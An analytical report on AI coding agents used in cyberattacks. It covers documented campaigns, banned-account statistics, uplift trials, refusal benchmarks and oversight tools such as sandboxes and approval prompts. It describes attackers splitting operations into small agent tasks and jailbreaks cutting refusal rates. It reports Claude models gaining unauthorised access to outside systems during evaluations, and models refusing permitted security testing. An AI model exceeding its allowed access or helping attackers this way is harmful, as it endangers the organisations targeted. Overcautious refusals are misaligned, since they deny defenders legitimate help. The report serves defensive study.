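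An attack on the Mexican government also involved models from two companies. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports Gambit Security's finding that one person broke into nine government agencies, including the national tax authority and the electoral institute, between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts to analyse flaws, write attack scripts and produce reports, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help analyse the stolen data. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* puts the theft at 150 gigabytes and about 195 million exposed records, slightly fewer than the "hundreds of millions" in Hackread's headline.

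An exposed server let researchers examine another operation, which they called Bissa scanner. The operation had carried out more than 900 successful exploits with help from Claude Code, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*. The server held over 13,000 files, and the researchers concluded that the operation was an organised effort to gain access to systems at scale. However, the exploit count doesn't show how many organisations were harmed, and a program that scans the internet for known weaknesses can reach a high number without much judgement from a model.

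Large technology companies have also published some evidence. Coker reported that Google's warning about coding tools included the mass credential theft with a multi-agent framework. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic did, Microsoft described how the Russian group reached hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi providers. This supports Anthropic's account of how the group attacked people, but not necessarily its account of what Claude did. OpenAI also reports on malicious use of its models, but Martin found less in-depth analysis of individual campaigns there than in Anthropic's September report, and no comparable indicators. Anthropic's prominence in the record may therefore reflect how much it publishes as much as how often attackers choose Claude.

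## How common is this misuse, and how much does AI add?

Public data do not show how often people use coding agents for attacks. The largest relevant data set comes from Anthropic, whose researchers studied 832 accounts the company had banned. It shows in some detail what those users asked Claude to do, but not what they could have done without it. Better evidence of how much AI adds comes from experiments in which some people attempt hacking tasks with AI and others without it.

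### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it.

They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods. In ATT&CK, tactics are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as avoiding detection, and techniques are ways of achieving them. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

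Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop attack capabilities, which nearly always included writing malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement within a breached network. Some users may never have broken into a network, and Anthropic may have banned others before they got that far, so the low figure doesn't show that Claude was bad at the task.

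Requests for help finding user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves of the year, while requests for phishing help fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a move towards the later stages of attacks, but the full study calls the change subtle. The most common techniques stayed much the same, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

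More strikingly, the researchers rated about 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% in the second. Most of this increase was probably from low to medium. Anthropic supplied an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts, to the telecommunications company Verizon. Munera (2026) notes in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that fewer than 1% of those accounts were at high or critical risk. The final version added only 39 accounts, too few to explain most of the increase.

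### How the risk score works

Each account received a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with any intelligence about who the user is. Claude itself graded the skill from the user's prompts and tool calls.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35 points, is about the model. It covers how far Claude could help with the requested harm and how risky the interface was. Coding agents and direct programming access get the most points for interface because they can automate actions.
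- Impact, worth up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack usually fails if an essential part is missing. Guru and colleagues added the parts instead because they wanted to find cases that deserved attention even when one part was missing or unclear.

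Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally makes a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Suppose, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, that intent is 0, the model's contribution is 0.9 and the potential impact is 0.6. Multiplying gives 0 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0, so an investigator would miss the case. The equally weighted mean is (0 + 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.5, which is high enough to notice. The same reasoning applies to a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim, where the missing part is the impact.

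The researchers acknowledge that, because the score adds points together, it measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed. It also doesn't isolate what the AI contributed. A skilled criminal with obvious intent gets many of the threat points whether or not Claude was much help.

### Why neither the interface nor the number of techniques predicted risk

The researchers found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between accounts that used only the chat interface, only direct programming access or only coding agents. They explain that 80% of the accounts used the coding agent Claude Code, so using it did little to set an account apart. Whether the user wanted help inside a victim's network mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, though part of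 this gap may come from how the score rates harmful activity.

The finding about interfaces is surprising because the score gives coding agents extra points. Either those points made little difference, or the chat users in the sample scored higher on something else. The selection of accounts could explain higher scores among chat users, because someone who asks a chatbot one vague question about malware leaves too little detail to classify. The chat users who made it into the study may therefore have been unusually serious. Only a fifth of accounts did not use Claude Code, so the comparison groups were also fairly small. The result is a reason not to treat the choice of interface as a warning sign, but it does not show that agents give attackers no advantage over chatbots.

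The number of techniques was also a poor predictor of the risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7% of the variation. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic reported in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a comparable number, and several low-risk accounts had more.

Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to its framework, which let Claude chain the techniques and choose many of the steps itself. A user who asked for advice on the same techniques one at a time could have an identical ATT&CK profile.

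ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration. Analysts can use it to record that someone stole a password and then logged in to another server, but not that a model decided to do so without waiting for a person. Every individual action observed in the study fitted an existing category. The researchers want MITRE, the organisation that maintains ATT&CK, to add categories that span multiple techniques, such as autonomous decision-making, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. These would be harder to apply than the existing categories, because usually only the AI provider can see that the model made the choice.

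### Why the figures give no rate of misuse

The study doesn't give the number of people who used Claude in that year, so the share of users who are attackers can't be calculated from the 832 accounts. The share of attackers who use coding agents can't be calculated either, because the 80% figure covers only banned Claude accounts with enough evidence to classify. It excludes criminals who use another company's model, run one on their own machines or don't use AI at all.

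The sample probably misses some careful attackers, who may have escaped detection, and some people who gave up after one attempt, who may have left too little to analyse. It is hard to tell which group is larger, and therefore whether the typical attacker is more or less dangerous than the typical account in the study.

Changes in detection make the rise from 33% to 56% especially hard to interpret. The classifier that Anthropic began building after the GTG-2002 case in August 2025 may have caught more people doing hands-on work in victims' networks during the second half of the study, even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed. They also say that a growing number of people use AI for cyber operations, which is plausible, but their figures are shares of the selected accounts, not counts of attackers.

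Records of actual break-ins avoid some of these problems but usually don't show whether the attacker used AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and finds that 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, more than began with stolen passwords. The 31% includes software flaws of all kinds, however they were found, so it is not an estimate of how many breaches involved AI. CGTN (2026) nevertheless reported it as a finding about "AI-detected vulnerabilities".

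### From use to uplift

Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. AI can slow people down, for example by leading them to pursue flaws that don't exist.

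The usage data don't show what the people behind the 560 accounts that used Claude to develop malware would have done without it. Some might have written the same program more slowly, some might have downloaded one, and others might have given up.

In its analysis of the earlier data, Verizon looked up how many known pieces of malware already used each technique that people had asked Claude about. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that it automated and scaled up attacks that defenders already knew how to detect.

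This is good evidence that most users weren't getting new kinds of attack from Claude, but weaker evidence that they gained little, because a beginner may be unable to adapt any of the 55 examples to a particular victim's system without help. Verizon's wider data set also ends in November 2025, and the company acknowledged early signs in 2026 that AI was getting better at finding and exploiting flaws.

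### Experiments with and without AI

The largest controlled trial of AI use by lower-skilled attackers is by RAND, a nonprofit research institution, for the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The AI group could use chatbots based on leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of steps against deliberately vulnerable systems.

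AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but these differences could be due to chance. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. The chatbots of 2025 did not make these tasks easy, but they may still have helped, because a trial can't detect much benefit when nearly everyone fails.

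Novices benefited most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the chatbot gave beginners some basic skills, or perhaps just enough motivation to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who didn't finish. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of the AI group had at least one request refused.

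RAND then repeated the challenges with Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a program got stuck.

This is a large change from the trial, in which people with a chatbot and eight hours almost always failed the harder challenges. But it tested an agent, not novices. The researchers inferred that anyone who could install Claude Code could do the same, which seems reasonable for these challenges. They also saw one model exploit progress that a different model had already made on the target, so some of the times may understate how long a model would need on its own. Nobody was watching for the attacks or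 trying to stop them, either.

A more recent experiment, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested people working with an agent on a less tidy task. It matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from a Chinese company. The other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a company-style network with only one section directly reachable from outside.

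The people with the agent made an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. Their average score, which gave more points for more serious findings, was about two and a half times as high. The person with the agent did better on both measures in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found a weakness on an internal machine, deeper in the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

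The researchers also ran the same agent once by itself. It scored 76, above the average of 66 for people who had its help, but never got into the internal network. They concluded that human involvement made deeper access possible. The logs somewhat support this, since people intervened most often after an initial break-in, frequently to tell the agent what to try next. But one run is weak evidence, because 7 of the 20 people with the agent also found nothing on an internal machine.

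The agent also made people less careful about what they had permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 people who used it went outside the authorised scope at least once, compared with two of those who worked without it. This is a serious problem for legitimate testers. Criminals have no authorised scope to respect, but careless scanning may get them noticed.

AI seems to help more with some parts of an attack than others. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque (2026) studied 24 experts and 24 novices doing reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Language models doubled the rate at which novices understood the software, bringing them up to the level of experts, but experts hardly benefited. EURECOM, a French research school, summarized the work in *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) and called finding flaws the worst use of the models because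 false alarms damaged trust and performance.

The NeuroGrid hacking competition provides a bigger but less controlled comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The organisers did not assign teams at random, so the AI teams may already have been more skilled or committed.

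Reports of the competition also disagree about who gained most from AI. Help Net Security wrote that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasised productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Both could be right if they describe different measures. Solving a first challenge greatly raises a weak team's solve rate, but a strong team that would have solved it anyway may gain mostly in output.

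### Labour saved or skill replaced?

AI can help existing attackers carry out more attacks by saving labour, and if it replaces skill, it can also create new attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separates these effects in nine models of cyberattacks by estimating the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The estimates are informed guesses rather than measurements, because they came from human experts and from language models simulating experts. Separating the effects is still useful, since an experiment that tests whether people can complete a task may miss an increase in how many attacks a skilled person has time for.

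Posts on cybercrime forums support the view that AI mainly saves labour for people who already have skills. Researchers from the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde searched a database of more than 100 million such posts for discussions of AI since November 2022. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that coding assistants were mostly useful to people who were already skilled and did little to lower the barrier to entry. This is consistent with Verizon's finding that people mostly used AI for well-known techniques, and with some of the live operations, in which experienced intruders gave an agent hours of work and spent only minutes themselves.

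Forums probably under-represent capable attackers, though, as Check Point suspected, and some of these discussions, which go back to 2022, concern much weaker tools.

The case that AI replaces skill has become stronger as agents have improved. Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", citing campaigns by individuals that would have needed skilled teams a year earlier. These cases show that AI can replace skill, but not how often it does, because a report on notable cases is less likely to include people who tried and failed. In the larger set of banned accounts, Anthropic found that the least skilled users applied Claude to about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20. The gap is small, but these figures count the techniques users sought help with, whether or not they carried them out successfully.

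RAND's second study is more persuasive because people with chatbots had failed the same challenges only months before. The low-skilled attacker in the OALABS logs also succeeded against real companies. Together, these are good evidence that attackers no longer need much expertise to break into poorly protected systems.

The results may differ on well-defended networks, where an attacker has to avoid being noticed and recover when someone cuts off access. None of these experiments tested that. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders, which would make the evaluations more expensive and their results dependent on the defenders' skill. Defenders would presumably have AI as well, so even a large gain for attackers in the existing tests need not mean an equally large rise in successful attacks.

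## When do coding agents refuse offensive work?

A refusal is the model's own decision not to do what the user asked. Models sometimes refuse authorized users and help attackers. The attacker in the OALABS logs ran more than 1,000 agent sessions with only ten recorded policy violations, while half of the AI users in RAND's trial, who had permission to attack practice systems, had at least one request refused. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but tests designed to measure refusals show the same problem.

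### How developers train refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, which includes malware and explanations of how malware works. This stage does not teach the model to decline requests. Developers later train the model to refuse, mostly using preferences between answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people consistently prefer a polite refusal to a working password stealer, the main model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Some developers replace the human judges with an AI that follows written principles. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model and trains the main one on pairs of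 preferred and rejected answers.

All of these methods depend on the training examples. If every security request in training were malicious, a model could learn to refuse anything that mentions an exploit, so developers also need examples of requests that sound alarming but deserve help. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a collection of examples called MOCHA. Its creators trained models on about 10,000 of them. Refusals of malicious requests rose by up to 32.4% on other test sets, and the models did as well as before on ordinary programming problems. This is encouraging, but those problems contain little security work, so they would not reveal whether a model had started refusing to help penetration testers.

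### What the request leaves out

In a chat, the wording of a request usually shows whether it is harmful. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a petrol bomb recipe and a request for a cake recipe. A request to test a website's login page for weaknesses is harder to judge because its wording doesn't show whether the system's owner agreed to the test, and the harm depends on that agreement, as with the RAPTOR files.

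An agent can use its tools to learn something about the site, but it usually has only the user's word about the agreement to test it. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer asked Claude Code to test a new login system on a staging site, a copy used for trials before release. Claude Code refused because it could not verify the user's authority. The refusal was right if the user was lying, but if the claim was true, it stopped an engineer from checking the login system before its public release. Asking for a signed contract would not have helped much, since attackers can forge one and the agent normally cannot check it with the company.

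Agents also work in many small steps, most of which look harmless in isolation. The espionage group GTG-1002 divided its attacks into small technical jobs for coding agents. According to Young and Moody, attacks in a test called JAWS-Bench succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model worked inside an agent harness as when it answered a plain prompt. Refusal behavior learned from single questions evidently carries over only partly to agents.

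### What refusal tests measure

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests, released between 2023 and 2025. Researchers send the requests to a model and count how many it refuses. In tests of insecure code, a researcher instead makes an ordinary request, such as for a login form, and checks whether the resulting code has a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The user is the attacker in a refusal test and a potential victim in an insecure-code test, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Young and Moody complain that work on "code security" routinely confuses the two kinds of test.

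Their own selection includes a borderline case, Innoc2Scam-bench, which consists of 1,559 innocent-looking requests from developers. A model fails if its code contains a link to a scam site. The requests contain no stated bad intent for the model to refuse, so the benchmark is arguably closer to an insecure-code test.

Refusal rates vary so much between test sets that a claim such as "this model refuses 60% of malicious requests" means little without the name of the test. On RMCBench, eleven models refused an average of 29% of requests. They refused 40% of those written in ordinary language, but only 12% of those that supplied existing code to work on. On MalwareBench, 29 models refused 61% of plain requests and 40% of versions disguised with known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's training. Most of these models are now old, and their scores are mainly useful for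 showing how much refusal rates depend on the test.

Refusal rates depend partly on whether the user asks for information or code. In an unpublished study by Young and Moody, thirteen models specialised for coding refused nearly all requests for harmful information but were more willing to write the corresponding program. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 95% of requests for information and 45% of requests for code. It would refuse 70% of a test set split evenly between the two, and 90% of a set in which nine-tenths of the requests were for information, without being any safer.

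It can also be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. A model may object at length and then provide the code, or write half of a program and stop. None of the thirteen sets included a standard measure of how often independent raters agreed on these labels, but MalwareBench compared its automated judge with experts on 300 answers, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the judge.

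The sets have large gaps in coverage. Ten use only single messages, and just two, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, follow an agent through a task. Few requests involve attacks on firmware (the software built into devices) or on the supply chain of packages that programmers reuse.

Young and Moody classify the sets by how a request reaches the model, how many turns the conversation takes and how openly the user states a harmful aim. They don't classify them by who owns the system under attack, which is the most serious omission for coding agents. The researchers decide in advance that a request is malicious, and the model has to reach the same conclusion from the text. One set, ASTRA, attaches a note to each request explaining why it is harmful. But some of its requests mention a professional purpose such as a penetration test, and a real tester could send the same words.

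### A benchmark that changes the target

Jones and colleagues, who worked at the security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, published a benchmark in June 2026 that varies the target. Its 29 challenges all involve websites of organisations in government, healthcare, transport or the power grid, and it has three levels of realism:

- At the simple level, the agent gets a bare demonstration page with a planted flaw. There are 20 of these challenges.
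- At the realistic level, the same 20 flaws are in detailed pages that the researchers blended into real organisations' websites.
- At the live level, nine further challenges use unaltered public websites. The agent may explore the site and write a plan for testing it, but must not attack it.

Eight models each attempted every challenge five times. All ran in OpenAI's Codex harness with approval prompts switched off, so Claude and Gemini may get different results in their makers' own tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether attempts had succeeded, although it was also one of the models tested.

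For the simple level, Jones and colleagues calculate how useful a model would be to a legitimate security team:

U = P × (1 − R)

P is proficiency, the share of the 20 challenges in which the agent found the flaw and showed how to exploit it. R is the refusal rate. The researchers measured P on a demonstration site that was openly a local test server, then measured R separately on the same site under a real organisation's web address. The site was fake both times, so every refusal counts as a mistake.

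Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time and had a utility of 74%. Its proficiency was therefore 0.74 ÷ 0.87, or about 85%. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time and had a utility of 13%, which gives 0.13 ÷ 0.15, or about 87%. The two models were about equally skilled, and refusals account for almost all of the difference in utility. Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of the time but had a utility of 2%, which Jones and colleagues attribute to its weakness as an agent.

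The formula assumes that a model is as skilled at the tasks it accepts under a real organisation's address as on the local server, which is reasonable because the sites are otherwise the same. However, utility measures only the benefit to legitimate users. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first because it rarely refused anything, not because it was good at recognising practice sites, and an attacker would have received the same help.

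The next table compares utility with refusals at each level.

| Model | Refusals, simple | Utility, simple | Refusals, realistic | Refusals, live (planning only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 5% or less | 4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | 5% or less | 0% |
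| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 0% | 21% | 0% |

### Why refusals fell as the targets became more realistic

These results look backwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to test every fake site and agreed to test every realistic one. This is probably because most of the models judged the request and paid little attention to the target.

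At the simple level, the clearest warning sign was the web address. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 justified their refusals by citing US computer crime law and saying that the address belonged to a live website. They hadn't established that the site was real, and it wasn't. At the realistic level, Jones and colleagues used longer instructions to keep the agents away from pages the researchers had not built. The new wording also made the work seem more legitimate. The researchers did not try both versions of the instructions on the same site, so it is unclear how much of the fall in refusals came from the wording and how much from the setting.

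The live level was also a milder test, because it asked only for exploration and a plan. Many people would consider that acceptable. Jones and colleagues reply that a person, or a less cautious model, could carry out the plan afterwards. They are right, but the same is true of much published security advice.

Agents sometimes comply because they don't recognise that a website is real, but this doesn't explain most of the compliance. The researchers cut off each transcript just after the agent first fetched the site and asked the model whether the site looked like a live system or a test. For the unaltered public websites, seven of the eight models answered correctly at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5.1 Codex 98% of the time. The agents nearly always went ahead with the task anyway. In another version of the realistic test, where superficial signs suggested that the site wasn't live, no model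 recognised it as live more than 15% of the time.

The researchers also asked the models why they had complied. At the live level, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose, although the instructions never had one. These explanations are weak evidence of why the models complied, because a model can produce a plausible reason afterward whether or not that reason influenced its decision.

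Jones and colleagues judged that, at the realistic level, a model should look at the site, see that it was real and then refuse. Eight models attempted each of 20 challenges five times, and they behaved this way in only 18 of the 800 runs, or about 2%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of those 18 runs and GPT-5.1 Codex for three.

That figure is a little unfair to the models because it excludes refusals made before the agent had inspected the site. GPT-5.2 refused 62 times, 49 of them without inspecting the site. If the aim is to protect a power company, refusing without touching its website is a good outcome. Counting every refusal, the models declined between 10% and 12% of the realistic runs. But GPT-5.2's habit of refusing without inspecting the site also made it useless on the fake sites, so Jones and colleagues have good reason to care about how a model reaches its decision.

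### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all replaced the models that this benchmark tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's newest models in November. The June percentages therefore describe how earlier models behaved, and current ones could be better or worse.

More recent figures come from system cards, which are companies' reports on a new model's capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a test in Claude Code with 61 malicious requests and 61 that Anthropic permits, each repeated ten times. Anthropic ran the test without the safeguards, such as classifiers, that it may apply to real users, so the results mostly reflect the model's own behavior.

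| Model | Permitted requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

These numbers look far better than June's, but the tests are too different to show that the models improved. The malicious requests in Anthropic's test include writing malware and building software to monitor people without their consent, and their wording makes the harm clear. The permitted requests include scanning a network and testing a website for weaknesses, so a model could score very well and still help a stranger probe a hospital's website.

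The average also doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1's failures to refuse, about 59 in 610 malicious runs, were spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. If every request had the same independent 9.7% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent one ten times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the failures were concentrated in a few requests, those would get through repeatedly and the rest almost never would.

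Models that refuse more malicious requests often refuse more legitimate ones too. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 was the most helpful with permitted security work and the least likely to refuse malicious requests. The trade-off is not strict, since Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious requests as Sonnet 5 but completed more of the permitted ones.

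Refusing openly malicious requests seems to be a different skill from doubting a user's claim to have permission. Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5, but Anthropic found it somewhat more willing to accept claims of authorisation that the model could not verify.

### Should agents inspect the target first?

Jones and colleagues propose that an agent should look at the target before deciding, for example by reading its pages and checking its security certificate. The agent would work out what kind of system it was dealing with, then decide on the basis of that evidence and the user's stated purpose. They divide targets into three classes:

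- Always refuse: systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, where an unauthorised test could cause catastrophic harm.
- Always allow: obvious practice systems, such as the servers used in hacking competitions.
- Depends on context: everything else.

This would prevent the most pointless refusals, such as when an engineer's private test copy uses a real web address. It might also prevent some accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Nobody was trying to misuse them. An agent that checked its target and acted on what it found might have stopped.

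However, a check can itself be unwelcome. Opening a public web page is an ordinary visit, but many attacks begin by systematically listing everything a system exposes, and doing so may set off the owner's alarms. Jones and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. They want agents to "enumerate the target surface" before deciding, but their live challenges are meant to test whether agents refuse to enumerate systems without authorisation. A sensible version of the proposal would limit the agent to what any visitor could see. That would often be enough to identify the target as a hospital, but not to find out whether the hospital had hired the user.

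Inspection is also useless if the agent ignores the result. Most of the models in the benchmark could tell that a public website was live, but they carried on. Developers would have to train agents to act on what they find, which is probably harder than training them to inspect.

An agent that strictly followed the always-refuse rule would turn away security staff at hospitals and power companies, which need security testing more than most organisations do. This may be acceptable where a mistake could endanger lives, but only if those defenders can get help some other way. Jones and colleagues present the four sectors as a first attempt and want policymakers and security professionals to refine them.

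The always-allow class is safer, provided it stays narrow. An exploit for a toy website with a planted flaw is of little use to a criminal, but one that works on a real product in a private lab may also work on everyone else's copy. GTG-10007, a group that Anthropic believes was based in Changsha, confirmed flaws in a major security product in its own lab. An agent that inspected the lab would have found a system that the group was free to attack.

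Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most security work falls into the class that depends on context. They left this class broad on purpose and give no rule for deciding the cases in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to test a medium-sized retailer's website. The agent can confirm that the site is real and belongs to the retailer, but this doesn't distinguish a hired tester from a thief, since both would have chosen the site for that reason. The agent has to take the user's word about permission unless someone outside the session, such as a provider that has checked the user's identity, can supply better evidence.

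## Who can see or stop what a coding agent does?

Five parties besides the user may be able to intervene, or may have information that the agent cannot check, but none of them sees the whole attack. They are the model provider, the maker of the development tool, the user's employer, the security software on the machine and the victim.

| Party | Can see | Can stop | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, tool calls, and the files and results that the harness sends back | The model's answers and the user's account | Manual work, other companies' models, and whether the target's owner agreed |
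| Tool maker | Whatever passes through its own servers | Accounts, features and access to particular models | Requests that go straight from the user's machine to a provider |
| Employer | Company computers and networks, and agent logs if it collects them | Commands, tools and connections on company machines | Personal computers and accounts |
| Security software where the agent runs | Programs starting, files changing, connections opening | Activity that it recognises as harmful | The prompt and the reason for a command |
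| Victim | Logins, traffic and changed files on its own systems | The intrusion, for example by closing the flaw or cancelling stolen passwords | The prompts, the plan and often the fact that an AI was involved |

### Five partial views

The provider can best see what the user is trying to do, because the harness sends the provider the conversation at every round. Anthropic tells its users that running the agent in a sandbox does not change what the model receives. A provider can also compare sessions. Guru and colleagues scored banned accounts on their combined activity in Claude's chat interface, Claude Code and direct programming access. Anthropic is developing ways to detect patterns that ATT&CK does not cover, such as long autonomous runs and operations through MCP servers.

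However, the provider learns what a command did only from the harness, which runs on the attacker's computer. The provider also can't recover data the attacker has already taken, such as that in the hacktivist GTG-50029's search engine.

The makers of Claude Code and Codex also provide the models those tools use. What other tool makers can see depends on how they build their tools. If requests pass through a maker's servers, the maker may see more than any single model provider, because it can see what the user sends to every model.

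An employer may know whether it has a contract to test someone's systems. The victim knows whether it agreed to a test but doesn't see the request to the agent, so it matters that providers warn victims, as Anthropic did after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic also shares technical indicators and attackers' methods with partners in government and industry. A victim that notices the intrusion itself can close a flaw or cancel a password without this help, and without knowing whether the attacker was a person or a model.

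Security software records actions but little of their context. According to Context Studios' *Running Codex Safely*, a vendor's summary of OpenAI's practice, this software's logs show that a program started or a file changed, and Codex's own logs can add the prompt, the approval and the tool call. Combining the two would help someone investigating a company's computer, but an attacker's own computer is unlikely to send either log to anyone who would object to the attack. Attackers can also use security products to test their malware, as the Russian group GTG-20006 did when its agents checked whether those products recognised it.

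### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Claude Code lets users and administrators write rules that allow an action, require the user's approval for it or forbid it. The harness checks the prohibitions first, so a narrower permission cannot create an exception to one. Anthropic says that the harness enforces these rules and that text in a prompt or an instruction file cannot change them. This makes them useful against a hijacked or overeager model. But a rule against a command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program run in another form. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold even then.

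Codex users can hand approvals to a second agent. According to OpenAI, this reviewer checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. It refuses actions that it rates as a critical risk, and allows high-risk ones only if the user's authorisation is clear enough. If the review fails, the action does not run. The reviewer considers only actions that already need approval, so work inside the sandbox continues without review.

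People who have to click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and offers sandboxing as a remedy, because the harness can prompt for approval less often if the operating system confines the agent. As Anthropic described it in May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox let shell commands write only to the project folder by default and connect only to approved internet domains, but they could still read most of the computer. The network filter allowed or blocked connections based on the destination's name and did not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. For companies that need more, Anthropic suggested a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

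The sandbox also covered only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files followed the permission rules instead. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything. Users had to switch the sandbox on, and if it couldn't start, Claude Code gave a warning and ran the commands without it, unless administrators had configured it to fail instead.

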